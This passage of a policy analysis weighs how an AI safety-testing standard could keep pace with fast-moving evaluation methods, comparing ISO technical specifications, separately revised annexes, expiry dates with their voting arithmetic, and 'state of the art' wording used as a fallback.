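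Technical specifications are quicker to approve than full standards. ISO reviews them after three years and normally renews them once, so they last about six years. But a specification that took a year to write would still be almost one major rewrite behind Anthropic's framework when published. It would also have less authority than a full standard, and in Europe it could not give companies a presumption of conformity. It would suit test methods that need a trial period, as long as nobody treats the first version as final.

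A committee could instead put lasting duties in the main text and test methods in an annex revised on its own schedule. This is probably the most useful remedy, but ordinary procedures would slow the revisions. ISO requires much the same votes to change a requirement in an annex as to change any other. Under the INCITS procedures, public review and the time allowed for dissatisfied commenters take about three months, even if nobody asks for another change. An annex could therefore keep pace with biological trials that developers run once or twice a year, but not with jailbreaks that spread within days.

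For those, the annex would have to refer to a test set that an outside institute updates, within limits the standard sets. European law adds a further delay. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a revised annex would not give companies a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

Expiry dates would force a committee to review old methods, but they would also help members who wanted no rule at all. On a committee of 24 with a two-thirds requirement, nine members could let a clause expire by voting against its renewal. Without an expiry date, they would need 16 votes to remove it. A clause should therefore not lapse automatically on its expiry date.

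By contrast, "state of the art" wording does not go out of date, but it is hard to audit, as the EU Code shows. It would have covered Anthropic's failure in 2024 to let models reason step by step in some tests, since that technique was already widespread. But it would not have settled whether to test every three or six months.

The phrase "state of the art" would work better as a fallback. If an annex expired before the committee approved a new one, a developer could keep using the old tests only if an independent reviewer published an opinion that the tests still matched the state of the art. Each developer would have to pay for that review before every major release, which would give companies a reason to help finish the new annex instead of blocking it.
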